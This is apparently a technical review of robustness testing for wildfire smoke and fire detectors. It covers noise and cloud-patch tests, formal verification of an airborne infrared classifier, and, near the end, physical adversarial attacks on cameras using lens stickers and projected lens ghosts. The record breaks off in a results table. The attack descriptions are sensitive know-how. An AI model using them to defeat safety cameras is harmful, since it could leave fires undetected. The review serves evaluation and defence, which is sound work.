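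This is plausible, because transformers usually need more data, but WARP didn't test it. Training both models on a quarter, half and all of the images could test whether the gap narrows with more data. There is also some evidence that a transformer can work reasonably well when trained on a small collection. An older and slower one, trained on NEMO images, reached an mAP of 42.3 in a study that Ide and Yang cite, though perhaps on different test images. Nobody has reported how noise affects that model.

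Several other explanations fit the result equally well. RT-DETR-l has ten times as many parameters as YOLOv8n, so it could more easily memorise details of the 2,704 training images that don't carry over to new ones. It is also only partly a transformer. It runs the image through a convolutional network and then applies attention to the resulting features, so noise passes through convolutions in both models. Finally, it has a selection step that favours candidate boxes that already overlap the true box well. Ide and Yang think this step makes small plumes harder to learn, and they use it to explain the model's lower accuracy on clean images. The same step could make the model fragile under noise, but other transformers don't necessarily have it.

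Training may also have contributed. The preprint lists an initial learning rate of 0.01 for both models, but researchers usually train transformers such as RT-DETR-l with a much smaller one. If the software used 0.01, RT-DETR-l may have been badly tuned. The enlarged training crops could also have hurt either model. A network can average out noise over the many pixels of a big plume, so training mostly on big plumes does little to teach it to find small, noisy ones.

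Ide and Yang report one training run per model. In the infrared tests, Medeiros and colleagues give a spread with each score, presumably across repeated runs. For the person detector, the spread was 0.9 points on unaltered images, 7.5 under noise and 10.1 under simulated fog. Models that score similarly on clean images can therefore differ considerably on degraded ones. Chance probably doesn't explain all of WARP's gap at a = 0.21, but a second pair of runs could easily give a different figure.

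Broader comparisons don't show a consistent advantage for transformers or convolutional networks. When Hamdan and colleagues tested their wildfire classifiers on a different image collection, the Swin Transformer lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy. Losses among the convolutional networks varied widely, from 12.7 points for ResNet18 to 5.0 for the deeper ResNet50 and 1.6 for the small MobileNetV2. Those losses came from new scenes rather than noise. On noisy surveillance images, *OD-VIRAT* (2025) found that both kinds of detector lost accuracy, and that the mAP of one transformer, Deformable-DETR, fell to about a third at the highest severity. WARP's result is good evidence that the RT-DETR-l it tested was more fragile than the YOLOv8n it tested, but weak evidence about transformers in general.

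### Motion, lost data and fog

Some smoke detectors use motion as well as appearance, but the available noise test on one of them gives little information about detection. Mahala, Khan and Kumar (2025), in *Reliable Smoke Detection via Optical Flow-Guided Feature Fusion and Transformer-Based Uncertainty Modeling*, estimate how each part of the scene moves between frames, a technique called optical flow, then feed the motion map and the image to a transformer. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, about a quarter of WARP's at a = 0.21, to four image sequences and measured how closely the noisy motion maps resembled the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. For Gaussian noise, the scores were 0.87 and 0.91 on two smoke scenes and 0.97 and 0.95 on two scenes without smoke.

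This shows that faint noise leaves the motion maps fairly intact, though less so where there is smoke. Mahala and colleagues did not report whether the transformer still recognised the smoke, although they report perfect accuracy on unaltered images. Their results for a second type, Poisson noise, are hard to interpret because they treated it as already present in the footage and so had no clean version for comparison. One of the 12 scores is 14.98, which is impossible on this scale and presumably a misprint.

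A smoke detector's score on WARP is a poor guide to how it would handle a failing video link. Ide and Yang suggest that their noise test is relevant to cameras in remote places, where a poor connection can badly distort the footage, but lost data more often leaves blocks, missing strips or frozen frames than a uniform grain. When Becker and colleagues ran a YOLO detector on 5,000 COCO images with many kinds of degradation, simulated camera and system faults caused abrupt failures that the usual noise and blur tests did not represent well.

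Fog is a more common problem for mountain cameras. Hamdan and colleagues tested a separate two-stage system, which detects motion between frames before classifying them, on scenes with fog and smoke-shaped mist. They report a true detection rate of 77.94% and a false alarm rate of 0.40%. If the false alarm rate applies to whole frames, a camera taking 8,640 frames a day would produce about 35 false alarms a day. The number would be higher if the rate applies to the small crops into which the researchers divide each frame.

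The 77.94% detection rate is harder to interpret because the paper describes these conditions as "negative-only", meaning that they contain no fires to detect. The figure may be the share of real fires found, or the share of mist that the system correctly identified as mist. Hamdan and colleagues also give no result for the same system in clear weather, so the figures don't show how much fog reduces accuracy. They do report that motion was necessary to keep false alarms low in these scenes, an effect that a single-frame test like WARP can't measure.

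A detector's performance under one kind of image degradation may be a poor guide to its performance under another. *Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes a classifier that also estimates its own uncertainty. Under blur, its accuracy stayed between 87.9% and 89.4%, and its uncertainty rose with the amount of blur, which would warn an operator that the image was poor. Under cloud, it wrongly reported heavy smoke with confidence, so an operator would get no such warning.

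## Cloud pictures pasted into smoke images

WARP's second test pastes a small picture of a cloud into each image and records whether the detector's output changes. Ide and Yang chose clouds because clouds were the most common cause of false alarms in earlier studies of smoke detection. Clouds also often drift past mountain cameras, so this perturbation is closer to everyday conditions than random noise.

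### One cloud in 625 places

Ide and Yang used one picture of a white, heaped cumulus cloud, at full brightness and 25 × 25 pixels. They divided each test image into 25 rows and 25 columns, pasted the cloud into the centre of one cell and ran the detector, then repeated this for all 625 cells. Across 1,661 images, this gave 1,038,125 placements per model. The models and images were the same as in the noise test, so every image contained real smoke.

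Ide and Yang don't specify whether they pasted the cloud before or after shrinking the image to 640 × 640 pixels, which affects its size in the detector's input. If they pasted it after shrinking, the cloud covered 0.15% of the image, close to the 0.175% that the average smoke box covers, and nearly filled its grid cell. But the original frames are much larger. Dewangan, Pande and colleagues (2021), in *FIgLib & SmokeyNet*, give sizes of 1536 × 2048 and 2048 × 3072 pixels for images from the same camera network. A cloud pasted into one of those would be only five to eight pixels wide after shrinking. Ide and Yang mention that the cloud could completely cover the smoke at one or two grid positions, which better fits a cloud pasted after shrinking.

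### What the three measures count

Ide and Yang treat an image as detected if the model draws at least one box anywhere in it, and as missed if it draws none. For each image i they then compute three rates:

αᵢ = (placements that turn a detected image into a missed one) / 625

βᵢ = (placements that turn a missed image into a detected one) / 625

γᵢ = (placements where a predicted box matches the cloud at an IoU of 0.50 or more) / 625

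They average each rate over all 1,661 images:

| | YOLOv8n | RT-DETR-l |
|---|---|---|
| Images detected without the cloud | 1,496 | 1,102 |
| Images missed without the cloud | 165 | 559 |
| Average α (detected to missed) | 8.67 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Average β (missed to detected) | 0.495 | 0.337 |
| Average γ (box on the cloud) | 3.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.44 × 10⁻⁵ |

YOLOv8n's α corresponds to 9 of the 1,038,125 placements. The γ values correspond to 32 placements for YOLOv8n and 98 for RT-DETR-l.

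### Which way the answers flipped

By these definitions, the cloud almost never hid smoke that the model had already detected. This happened nine times in about a million placements for YOLOv8n and never for RT-DETR-l. The large values are for β, which covers images where the model detected nothing until the cloud was added.

Ide and Yang describe the opposite of what their table shows. They write that a cloud in even one of the 625 positions "easily" flips a smoke-positive prediction, and that both models are robust when they predict no smoke. The discussion added to the journal version gives flip probabilities of about 50% and 34% for the smoke-positive prediction, but those are the β values. A reader who relied on the text would conclude that a small cloud hides a fire up to half the time, whereas the table shows that this hardly ever happened.

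Every test image contained smoke, so a β flip, in which the model goes from no box to one box, corrects its answer for the image as a whole, though perhaps for the wrong reason. Even if the model boxed the cloud, a watchstander checking the alert would still see a picture of a real fire.

The α values are only partly reassuring because α is a lenient measure. An image still counted as detected if the cloud made the box around the smoke disappear but the model drew another box elsewhere. Drops in confidence didn't affect α as long as some box remained. For example, a cloud that lowered the score from 0.7 to 0.4 would stop a system with a threshold of 0.5 from raising an alarm, but might not change α.

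Ide and Yang also suggest that RT-DETR-l's α of zero may reflect an advantage of transformers, which relate distant parts of an image and so might be less affected by a small local change. Nine placements are too few to support this, since they could all come from one or two images in which YOLOv8n had barely detected the smoke before the cloud was pasted in. RT-DETR-l also had fewer detections to lose, and the 1,102 images in which it detected something were probably the easier ones.

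### A limit that the β values break

The β values have a more basic problem, which is that one of them is impossible under the published formula. An image that the model had already detected can't go from missed to detected, so its βᵢ is always 0. A missed image has a βᵢ of at most 1, if the cloud produces a detection from every position. The average over all images therefore can't exceed the share of images that the model missed:

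YOLOv8n: 165 / 1,661 = 0.099

RT-DETR-l: 559 / 1,661 = 0.337

YOLOv8n's reported β is 0.495, five times its limit. The model missed 165 images but would have had to miss at least 822 to reach that value. RT-DETR-l's β equals its limit to three decimal places. If that figure is accurate, the cloud produced a detection in all 559 missed images from almost every position, including the far corners. At most 45 of the 349,375 placements on those images could have failed without changing the rounded figure.

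Ide and Yang may have averaged β over only the missed images. Both β values would then be possible, but RT-DETR-l's would match its miss rate only by coincidence. They would also have treated α differently. Dividing 9 flips by all 1,038,125 placements gives the reported 8.67 × 10⁻⁶, but no whole number of flips gives that value if only the detected images count.

The γ counts provide another check. If the β values were averaged over missed images alone, they would correspond to about 51,000 new detections for YOLOv8n and 118,000 for RT-DETR-l. The models drew a box that fitted the cloud in only 32 and 98 placements, so such boxes could account for fewer than one in a thousand of the new detections. For the rest, the model would have had to box something else or draw a box that fitted the cloud badly. A cloud next to a plume might cause this by merging with it, but a cloud on the other side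 of the picture should have little effect.

A difference between the two runs that had nothing to do with the cloud would explain this better. If the software used a lower confidence threshold for the images with clouds, for example, or saved them in a different format, some missed images would become detected no matter where the cloud was. A control run with a fully transparent patch would reveal this, but Ide and Yang don't report one. For RT-DETR-l, the explanation may be even simpler. If the software counted images without a box instead of images whose answer had changed, it would have returned 0.337 even if the cloud had no effect. That wouldn't explain YOLOv8n's 0.495.

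Ide and Yang may also have swapped the labels of α and β. A swap would fit most of their text and keep both values within their limits, since the models detected 90% and 66% of the images. But it would mean that one small cloud, usually far from the smoke, hid the smoke in more than half of all placements on detected images. They also state that they saw no smoke-to-null flips for RT-DETR-l, which agrees with the labels as printed.

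The journal version, published in January 2025, has the same α and β values and the same counts of detected and missed images as the preprint, so peer review did not resolve the inconsistency. Ide and Yang write in the preprint that their code is in a public GitHub repository, but four searches did not find the repository. Until someone checks the code or repeats the test, the β values are best left out of comparisons between the models. The α values are at least consistent with the formula and the number of placements.

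### When the detector boxed the cloud

The γ results are the soundest part of the test because the published breakdown by image reproduces the averages exactly. YOLOv8n boxed the cloud once in each of 32 images, or in about one placement in 32,000. RT-DETR-l did so once in 85 images, twice in five and three times in one, a total of 98 placements in 91 images, or about one in 11,000. These rates support Ide and Yang's description of such deceptions as "relatively rare", but are harder to reconcile with the journal abstract, which describes both models as generally struggling to tell the cloud patches from real smoke.

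Even these small counts may overstate how often the cloud fooled the models. The measure compares each predicted box with the cloud's position but doesn't check whether the model had already drawn the same box on the original image. If the cloud lands on a small plume and the model keeps its box there, the test counts the model as fooled.

Geometry can be used to estimate how often this could happen. Suppose the smoke box is a square the same size as the cloud, and the cloud nearly fills its grid cell. If the smoke is placed randomly relative to the grid, there is a 24% chance that one of the 625 positions overlaps its box with an IoU of at least 0.50. If 8% of the test images had such smoke boxes, and YOLOv8n kept its box in place each time, coincidence alone would produce about 32 deceptions.

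Such a coincidence can happen only once per box, because neighbouring clouds don't overlap and a fixed box can't match two of them. YOLOv8n boxed the cloud exactly once in all 32 of its images, and RT-DETR-l did so in 85 of its 91, as expected if the matches were coincidences. In the other six images, RT-DETR-l was deceived two or three times, so either it drew several boxes to begin with or its box followed the cloud.

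Ide and Yang recognise the overlap problem. They set aside the cases where the cloud completely covered the smoke and report that, in the others, the cloud was near the smoke when it fooled the models. They suggest that parts of the cloud merged with the plume, and that the models may have treated the cloud as the plume's origin even when the plume's direction was inconsistent with this. But they don't subtract the overlapping cases from the totals. A simple baseline would be to count how many boxes on the unaltered images already match one of the 625 positions.

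RT-DETR-l's γ is about three times YOLOv8n's, although RT-DETR-l detected smoke in fewer images, so coincidence probably doesn't explain the whole difference. RT-DETR-l may have been more easily fooled, or it may have drawn more boxes per image, a number Ide and Yang don't report. They attribute its higher rate to the selection step that may also weaken its detection of small plumes, but say the result needs more testing.

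The million placements also provide much less evidence than a million independent tests would, because they all use the same cloud picture and many of the images show the same scenes. Only five images fooled both models, and four of those came from a single camera site, SMER TCS9. Ide and Yang's examples of RT-DETR-l drawing two and three boxes around the cloud both come from Otay Mountain on the same day in August 2019. One difficult view could therefore account for a good part of the result.

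### The band around the horizon

Ide and Yang mapped the positions where the cloud deceived each model. They report a slight bias towards the centre for both models, with most deceptions in the horizontal band across the middle of the picture. With only 32 and 98 deceptions spread over 625 positions, the maps can show only a rough pattern.

The smoke boxes that annotators drew on the test images also cluster in this band. Ide and Yang suggest that annotators notice smoke most easily once it rises above the horizon, which usually runs through the middle of the frame. In the journal version, they add that this annotation bias may have led the models to focus too much on that region.

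However, the models trained on the separate NEMO collection, so they can't have learned the pattern from the test images, and Ide and Yang don't report where smoke lies in NEMO's cropped pictures. The models may have learned to expect smoke near the middle, but the test doesn't show that they did. The pattern may not be a bias either. In a mountaintop camera's view, most distant ground lies just below the horizon, so new smoke should appear there however carefully people label it.

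If the models tend to box the cloud when it is on or beside the smoke, the deceptions will cluster wherever the smoke does. Shifting the frames up or down before running the test would help to distinguish this explanation from a learned preference for the middle rows. The deceptions would move with the horizon if closeness to smoke matters, but would stay in the middle rows if the models had learned to favour them.

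Dewangan and colleagues, who built the smoke detector SmokeyNet, cut the top 352 of 1,392 rows from each frame, about a quarter of the picture, to avoid false alarms from clouds. This removes little early smoke, which rarely reaches that high. But low clouds near the horizon remain in view, and they were a recurring cause of false alarms for SmokeyNet.

### Scenes without smoke

Like the noise test, the cloud test can't measure false alarms on landscapes without a fire, which make up nearly all of a camera network's frames. The γ values are a poor substitute for that false alarm rate. The rate could be much lower if most deceptions depend on nearby smoke, but it could also be higher because a real sky holds many clouds of different shapes.

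Suitable images were available in FIgLib, the collection that Dewangan and colleagues describe, which holds nearly 25,000 frames of 315 fires from the same camera network. Each sequence typically runs from 40 minutes before the fire starts to 40 minutes after, so about half the frames show the view without smoke. Pasting the cloud into those frames would have measured false alarms directly, and comparing results from before and after ignition would have shown whether the cloud fools a model only when real smoke is beside it.

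Detectors do mistake real clouds for smoke. In *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning*, Govil, Welch and colleagues (2020) deliberately included clouds and fog in the roughly 85,000 smoke-free pictures used to train their detector, but they show an example in which it still mistook a cloud for smoke. They also show a plume that they think the detector missed because it resembled fog. *Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (2022) describes a system that can mistake clouds, fog and chimney smoke for wildfire smoke, so a person confirms each alert.

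The test also leaves out motion, although *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023) notes that changes over time can generally distinguish smoke from clouds. SmokeyNet uses such changes by comparing each frame with the previous one, taken about a minute earlier. To run WARP's test on such a model, a researcher would have to decide how the cloud moves between frames. A cloud pasted into only the later frame would seem to appear suddenly, much as new smoke does, so the test might exaggerate the model's weakness.

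### Optimised patches

WARP's cloud is a natural-looking object that nobody adjusted to exploit a particular model. An adversarial patch, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a small picture whose pixels an attacker has optimised to cause an error across many backgrounds, positions and sizes. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch freely, and the result often looks like an abstract, colourful blob. An optimised patch of the same size would probably fool a smoke detector far more often than WARP's cloud did, so the low α and γ values are weak evidence of resistance to a deliberate attack. Clouds are much more likely to appear in the field, though, because they occur naturally, while someone has to make a patch and get it into the picture. An attacker can also optimise a cloud. *Defense Against Adversarial Cloud Attack on Remote Sensing Salient Object Detection* describes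 an attack on models that pick out the main objects in remote sensing images. The attack adjusts the exposure and adds a perturbation while keeping the result close to an ordinary cloudy picture, so a person checking the image might not notice it.

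## Proofs about an airborne infrared fire detector

WARP's cloud test tried 625 positions in each image, but it couldn't rule out failures at untested sizes, brightnesses or positions. Gradient attacks can't rule out failures either, because a better attack may succeed where a weaker one failed. Formal verification can rule out failures within a predefined set of inputs. A program called a solver tries to prove that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't.

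The veriFIRE project has applied this method to an airborne wildfire detector. It is a collaboration between Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The project published a concept paper in 2022 and its main results in June 2026.

### How a solver reaches a proof

Take a toy detector with one input x, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and two neurons:

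h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

score = 3 − h₁ − h₂

The detector raises an alarm if the score is at least 1.5. A tester could try x = 0.1, x = 0.2 and so on, but would always leave the values in between untested.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to cover every x from −1 to 1, since it passes the whole range through the network at once. Over this range, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the score can't fall below 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. This bound is below the threshold, so it doesn't prove that the alarm always goes off. The bound is too low because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, whereas h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1, where h₂ is 0.

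Splitting the problem into cases removes the error. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0, and if x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0. The score lies between 2 and 3 in both cases. Since the two cases cover every input, the score always exceeds 1.5, which completes the proof. With a threshold of 2.5, no proof would exist, and the solver would find a counterexample such as x = 1, where the score is 2.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. α,β-CROWN, the solver veriFIRE used for its 2026 results, bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the toy detector, h₁ never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so the score is at least 2 and the solver doesn't need to split. In larger networks the lines fit less closely, so the solver adjusts their slopes to tighten the bounds, then splits any neurons that remain undecided. Each split can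 double the number of cases, so 20 undecided neurons can produce about a million.

A solver checks whether any input in the set breaks the property. SAT (satisfiable) means one does, and the solver returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT (unsatisfiable) means none does, so the property is proved. A timeout means the solver reached its time limit without an answer, so the property remains undecided.

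Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an UNSAT answer is only as reliable as the solver. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The judges marked one of its answers wrong, on a set of problems designed to contain well-hidden counterexamples. Eight of the 13 solvers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The competition doesn't yet require solvers to output proofs that a separate program could check. Many solvers also assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its numbers, so a result very close to the limit can change from one computer to another.

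### The detector and what its buyers wanted

Elbit designed the system for aircraft ranging from small drones to large crewed planes. Its infrared sensors point in several directions. The system's first network selects crops from the images, and the second, a classifier, judges them. The veriFIRE team verified only the classifier. Its input is a crop of 25 × 25 pixels from two successive frames, or 1,250 numbers. Three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, with 92,481 parameters in all, reduce them to a single score. The team set the alarm threshold, τ, by running the classifier on recorded flights and choosing a value that kept false alarms acceptably rare.

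The 2026 *veriFIRE* paper is unclear about whether the system is in service. One passage describes it as under consideration for use on aircraft, and another describes its networks as already deployed in the operational system.

Most research on verifying image networks concerns adversarial robustness. The project's 2022 paper, also called *veriFIRE*, reports that potential clients had little interest in this. They wanted the detector to behave predictably, so that if it detects a small fire in a scene, it will definitely detect a stronger one there. The ideal proof would show that the classifier recognises every possible fire in every possible image, but the team found that requirement too hard to state rigorously. They settled on two narrower properties, concerning the fire's intensity and the sensor's blur.

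### A stronger fire should not score lower

The team trained and tested the classifier on simulated fires in real infrared recordings. Let b₁ and b₂ be the earlier and the current background frame, t a fire pattern of standard strength, and α the fire's intensity. The simulator adds the fire to the current frame only:

x(α) = (b₁, b₂ + α × t)

If f is the classifier's score, the property, called monotonicity, is

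f(x(α)) ≥ f(x(1)) for every α from 1 to 2

The 2022 paper proposed a stricter version, in which a stronger fire must score at least as high as any weaker one. The team tested a version that compares each score only with the score at α = 1. A classifier could satisfy the tested version with scores of 0.40 at α = 1, 0.60 at α = 1.5 and 0.45 at α = 2. With a threshold of 0.5, it would detect the medium fire and miss the strongest. The tested version still guarantees that if the classifier detects the fire at α = 1, it also detects it at every intensity up to twice as strong.

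A solver expects a network, a range for each of its inputs and a limit on its output. It has no built-in way to express "this scene with a fire of varying strength". The team therefore placed one extra layer in front of the classifier. The layer has a single input, s, which stands for the intensity:

L(s) = b + s × t

Here b contains both background frames, and t is zero everywhere in the earlier frame. The layer stores the background and the fire pattern as fixed numbers. If a pixel has a background value of 40 and a pattern value of 3, the layer outputs 43 at s = 1 and 46 at s = 2. Together, the layer and the classifier form a network that turns one number, s, into a score. The solver only has to search between s = 1 and s = 2 for a score below f(L(1)), which the team calculated beforehand.

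The team ran one query for each of 2,011 pairs of a background and a fire pattern:

| Result | Queries | Share | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved (UNSAT) | 1,134 | 56.39% | 237 seconds |
| Counterexample (SAT) | 877 | 43.61% | 212 seconds |

The solver answered every query within five minutes on a single processor, and the whole set took about 126 processor-hours. The 2022 paper had also defined global consistency, which requires the stricter version to hold for every fire pattern and every background. One counterexample disproves that, so the tested classifier isn't globally consistent.

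The 44% failure rate counts any fall in score as a failure, but a fall does harm only if it crosses the alarm threshold τ. A fall from 0.95 to 0.93 counts the same as one from 0.55 to 0.10. The paper doesn't report how far the scores fell, how many fell below τ, or how many of the fires the classifier had detected at α = 1. Some of the falls could be rounding errors, because the score exactly equals its limit at s = 1 and the paper mentions no tolerance.

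The team could find out how many of these failures matter by rerunning the queries with a different limit. For each fire that the classifier detects at s = 1, the solver would search for a higher intensity at which the score falls below τ. Any counterexample would be a stronger fire that the system misses.

Ordinary testing would also work well here, because the query has only one input. Running the classifier at 1,000 intensities for each pair would probably reveal most of the failures and show how large they are, though it couldn't rule out a narrow dip between two tested values. The blur property has four inputs, so testing 1,000 values of each in every combination would take a trillion runs per background.

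### Detection should survive the sensor's blur

From far away, a new fire covers less than one pixel of the infrared sensor. Its appearance in the image depends mainly on the optics, which spread its energy over neighbouring pixels. Small manufacturing differences make this blur vary even between sensors of the same model, so two aircraft could record the same fire differently.

The sensor's manufacturer supplies a function, ψ(u, v, σ), that describes the blur. Here u and v give the fire's position within the central pixel, and σ controls how widely the energy spreads. The function returns 25 values, one for each pixel in a 5 × 5 patch, and multiplying them by the fire's intensity, I, gives the patch that the sensor would record. The property is

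f(b with I × ψ(u, v, σ) added to the current frame) ≥ τ

for every u and v from −0.5 to 0.5, every plausible σ and every intensity from I₀ to I₁. A counterexample to this property is a missed fire, since the score has fallen below the alarm threshold.

The team chose the minimum intensity, I₀, after the classifier detected fires of that strength satisfactorily in random trials. The maximum, I₁, reflects the limits of the sensor. The ranges for blur and intensity are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the test was.

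The manufacturer's function contains operations that current solvers don't handle well, so the team trained a small network with 18,521 parameters to imitate it. The network takes the four numbers u, v, σ and I and outputs the 25 pixel values. A fixed layer adds these to the centre of the current frame, and the classifier scores the result. As with monotonicity, the solver receives a single combined network, but this one has four inputs instead of one.

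Each query had one graphics processor (GPU) and a limit of four hours:

| Result | Queries | Share | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved (UNSAT) | 548 | 27.3% | 8,014 seconds |
| Counterexample (SAT) | 212 | 10.5% | 43.5 seconds |
| Timeout | 1,251 | 62.2% | stopped at 14,400 seconds |

The extra inputs are one reason blur was so much harder than monotonicity. Dividing one range into ten parts gives ten cases, but dividing four ranges this way gives 10,000. The blur network also adds neurons that the solver may have to split.

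### What the blur results mean

The solver answered 760 queries and found a missed fire in 28% of them. The share is probably lower among the queries that timed out after four hours. The solver took less than a minute on average to find a counterexample but more than two hours to complete a proof, so a timeout is more likely to be a slow proof than an undiscovered failure. The share of all backgrounds that allow a missed fire is between 10.5%, if the property holds for every unanswered query, and 72.7%, if it fails for every one. It is probably much closer to 10.5%.

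These percentages don't measure the share of fires that the system would miss in use. A query fails if even one combination of position, blur and intensity in the permitted range defeats the classifier, and that combination might be rare, such as the faintest permitted fire with the widest blur. Random trials under realistic conditions are a better way to estimate how often the system misses fires. The solver found 212 backgrounds on which the classifier could miss a fire at or above the intensity that the team had judged detectable. Engineers can examine each case and retrain the classifier on similar ones.

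The paper gives the number of blur queries as 1,698 in its description of the setup, based on a subset of the backgrounds, but as 2,011 in the results section. The second number is probably right for the published results, because the counts for the three outcomes add up to 2,011.

The reported mean solving time is also misleading. The paper gives 2,188 seconds, or about 36 minutes, for all the queries. That figure matches the other results only if each timeout counts as zero seconds:

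(212 × 43.50 + 548 × 8,013.98 + 1,251 × 0) / 2,011 ≈ 2,188

Counting each timeout as the full four hours raises the mean to about 11,146 seconds, or just over three hours. The blur queries would then have used about 6,200 GPU-hours, 80% of them on queries that timed out. The higher figure is the relevant one for a company deciding whether to run such checks on every new version of a model.

### What the proofs leave out

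Each proof applies to one recorded background, so the 548 blur proofs are more like very thorough tests than a general guarantee. They don't show that the classifier will detect a fire over a neighboring valley, even if the landscape looks similar.

The fires are also simulated, by adding a fire pattern to a background. This is a reasonable approximation while the fire is smaller than a pixel, and according to the 2022 paper, Elbit's clients accept the practice. It would be less suitable for a larger fire or one that smoke partly hides. The queries assume that the earlier frame contains no trace of the fire. If a weak fire is already visible there, the real system relies on a separate processing step, which the proofs don't cover.

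A blur proof strictly applies to the network that imitates the manufacturer's function, not to the function itself. The team found that the imitation's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise, but it measured them on sample inputs and didn't prove a limit for the whole range. Even a small error could push a score that is just above τ below it. The queries also don't vary the sensor's noise, so each proof covers only the noise in the recorded background. The team could address both problems by letting each of the 25 patch values vary slightly, but this would add 25 inputs to queries that already time out in most cases. It plans to verify the blur network in future work.

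The proofs also do not cover the network that proposes the crops. If that network misses a fire, the classifier never receives the crop, so the system misses the fire even if the classifier would have recognised it.

The proofs also do not cover an attacker who tampers with the image data. The solver could change only the fire's intensity in the monotonicity queries, and only its position, blur and intensity in the blur queries. At most 25 of the crop's 1,250 values changed, and always in a pattern that a fire could produce. An attacker could change all 1,250 values independently, as PGD does, so a classifier that passes both of veriFIRE's tests could still fail.

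### From small crops to whole camera images

Smoke detectors for fixed cameras are much larger than veriFIRE's classifier. YOLOv8n, the smaller of the two detectors that Ide and Yang tested, has 3.2 million parameters according to its developer, Ultralytics, or about 35 times as many as the classifier. At its standard resolution, its input also has almost 1,000 times as many values per image. The veriFIRE team notes that real industrial models are often larger than the ones it studied, and that solvers need to improve before verification can be a routine part of development.

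The property is also harder to define for object detectors. For a classifier, the solver has to bound one score, but an object detector outputs many boxes, each with its own position and confidence. *VerifIoU* (2024) describes a way to calculate how far the overlap between a predicted box and the true one can fall when the image changes. It covers a network that draws a single box around a runway, and leaves YOLO models to future work. *ROSAR* (2024), which covers detectors for sonar images, describes verification as infeasible in most cases for networks as large as the object detector YOLOX, and uses adversarial attacks instead.

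Solvers have since handled some much larger networks. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A high parameter count therefore doesn't by itself rule out a proof. The difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary and by how much, and some of the VGG16 problems allowed only a single pixel to change.

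The competition also included a simplified YOLO detector, and α,β-CROWN solved 66 of its 72 problems. The property to be proved is close to what a fire service needs, because at least one box must still identify the object with a confidence above the threshold after any small change to the image. However, the team behind α,β-CROWN proposed this set of problems. The team's detector has a much smaller core than the original YOLOv2, and its training included attacked images. The images measure 52 × 52 pixels, and YOLOv8n takes in about 150 times as many values. At that size, the average smoke plume in the Californian test images would be about two pixels wide.

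Transformers are even harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, fewer than veriFIRE's classifier, and α,β-CROWN solved 123 of the 200 problems on them. In each problem, every pixel value could change by one brightness level, and the solver had 100 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team proposed these problems too and had already removed the easiest ones, so the solver would probably have done better on a random selection. But RT-DETR-l, the transformer that lost most of its accuracy in the WARP noise test, has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks.

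A more practical starting point for smoke cameras may be a property with very few inputs, like veriFIRE's. *DeepCert* (2021) describes haze and blur for image classifiers with one strength setting each. A simple model of haze blends every pixel towards grey:

L(s) = (1 − s) × image + s × grey

Uniform haze of strength s can be modelled as the original image plus s times the difference between grey and the image. This has the same form as the layer that veriFIRE placed before its classifier. A solver could therefore check whether a smoke detector still detects a plume at every haze strength up to some limit, varying only s however large the image is. The detector's size would still make the proof difficult, and real fog is rarely so even. But a counterexample would give the operator a specific haze strength at which the detector misses a plume it detects in clear air.

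## Attacks through the lens, the scene and the network link

To use a perturbation against a working fire camera, an attacker has to alter the lens, the scene or the data on its way to the model. Several searches found no published experiment that does this to a wildfire camera, and one search found no reported intrusion into a fire camera network. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other cameras and from a few incidents in which people damaged or robbed fire detection sites.

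### Stickers on the lens

Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, covered a camera's lens with a mostly transparent sticker that carried a few small coloured dots. A dot that close to the lens is out of focus, so it appears in the picture as a faint, blurred spot. At each pixel the spot mixes the original value x with the dot's colour c:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αc

This resembles the formula for uniform haze, except that α is highest at the centre of the spot and fades to zero towards its edge. The attacker can choose the position and colour of each dot, but the blur prevents the fine patterns that FGSM uses. Li and colleagues used the weights of a ResNet-50 classifier to choose the positions and colours, aiming to give one type of object one particular wrong label from any angle.

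They then filmed five videos of 1,000 frames, each with a different pairing of object and wrong label. One sticker was meant to make the classifier label a keyboard as a computer mouse. On average, the classifier gave the intended wrong label in 52.5% of frames, the correct label in 26.7% and some other label in 20.7%. The 49.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with more dots. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the same scenes without a sticker. On ordinary test photographs, the classifier recognised 85% of keyboards and 64% of street signs, so the stickers probably caused most of the errors but not all of them.

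A sticker on the lens turns with the camera, so one sticker would affect every view in a full circle, but it would have to work in all those views and in changing light. Li and colleagues targeted a nearby object, whereas an early plume may cover less than 0.2% of the frame, much less than one of the sticker's blurred spots. They also attacked a classifier, not an object detector. *The Unseen Adversaries* mentions a later translucent lens patch, made by Zolfi and colleagues in 2021, but nobody seems to have tried either attack on smoke.

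An attacker would need the model's weights and would have to touch the lens. Anyone who can touch the lens can also cover it, but the sticker is harder to notice, since Li and colleagues expected most viewers to dismiss the spots as dust.

### Light aimed at the camera

A bright light can bounce between the elements of a lens and leave pale shapes, called ghosts, elsewhere in the picture. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used a projector to put patterns into these ghosts without touching the camera. The camera's automatic exposure helped the attack by darkening the rest of the scene in response to the light.

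In the first tests, the attacker knew the type of camera but nothing about the classifier, which identified traffic signs. Success meant that the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted:

| Distance | Pattern, in blocks | Success creating a false sign | Success altering a real sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 32 × 32 | 41% | 33% |
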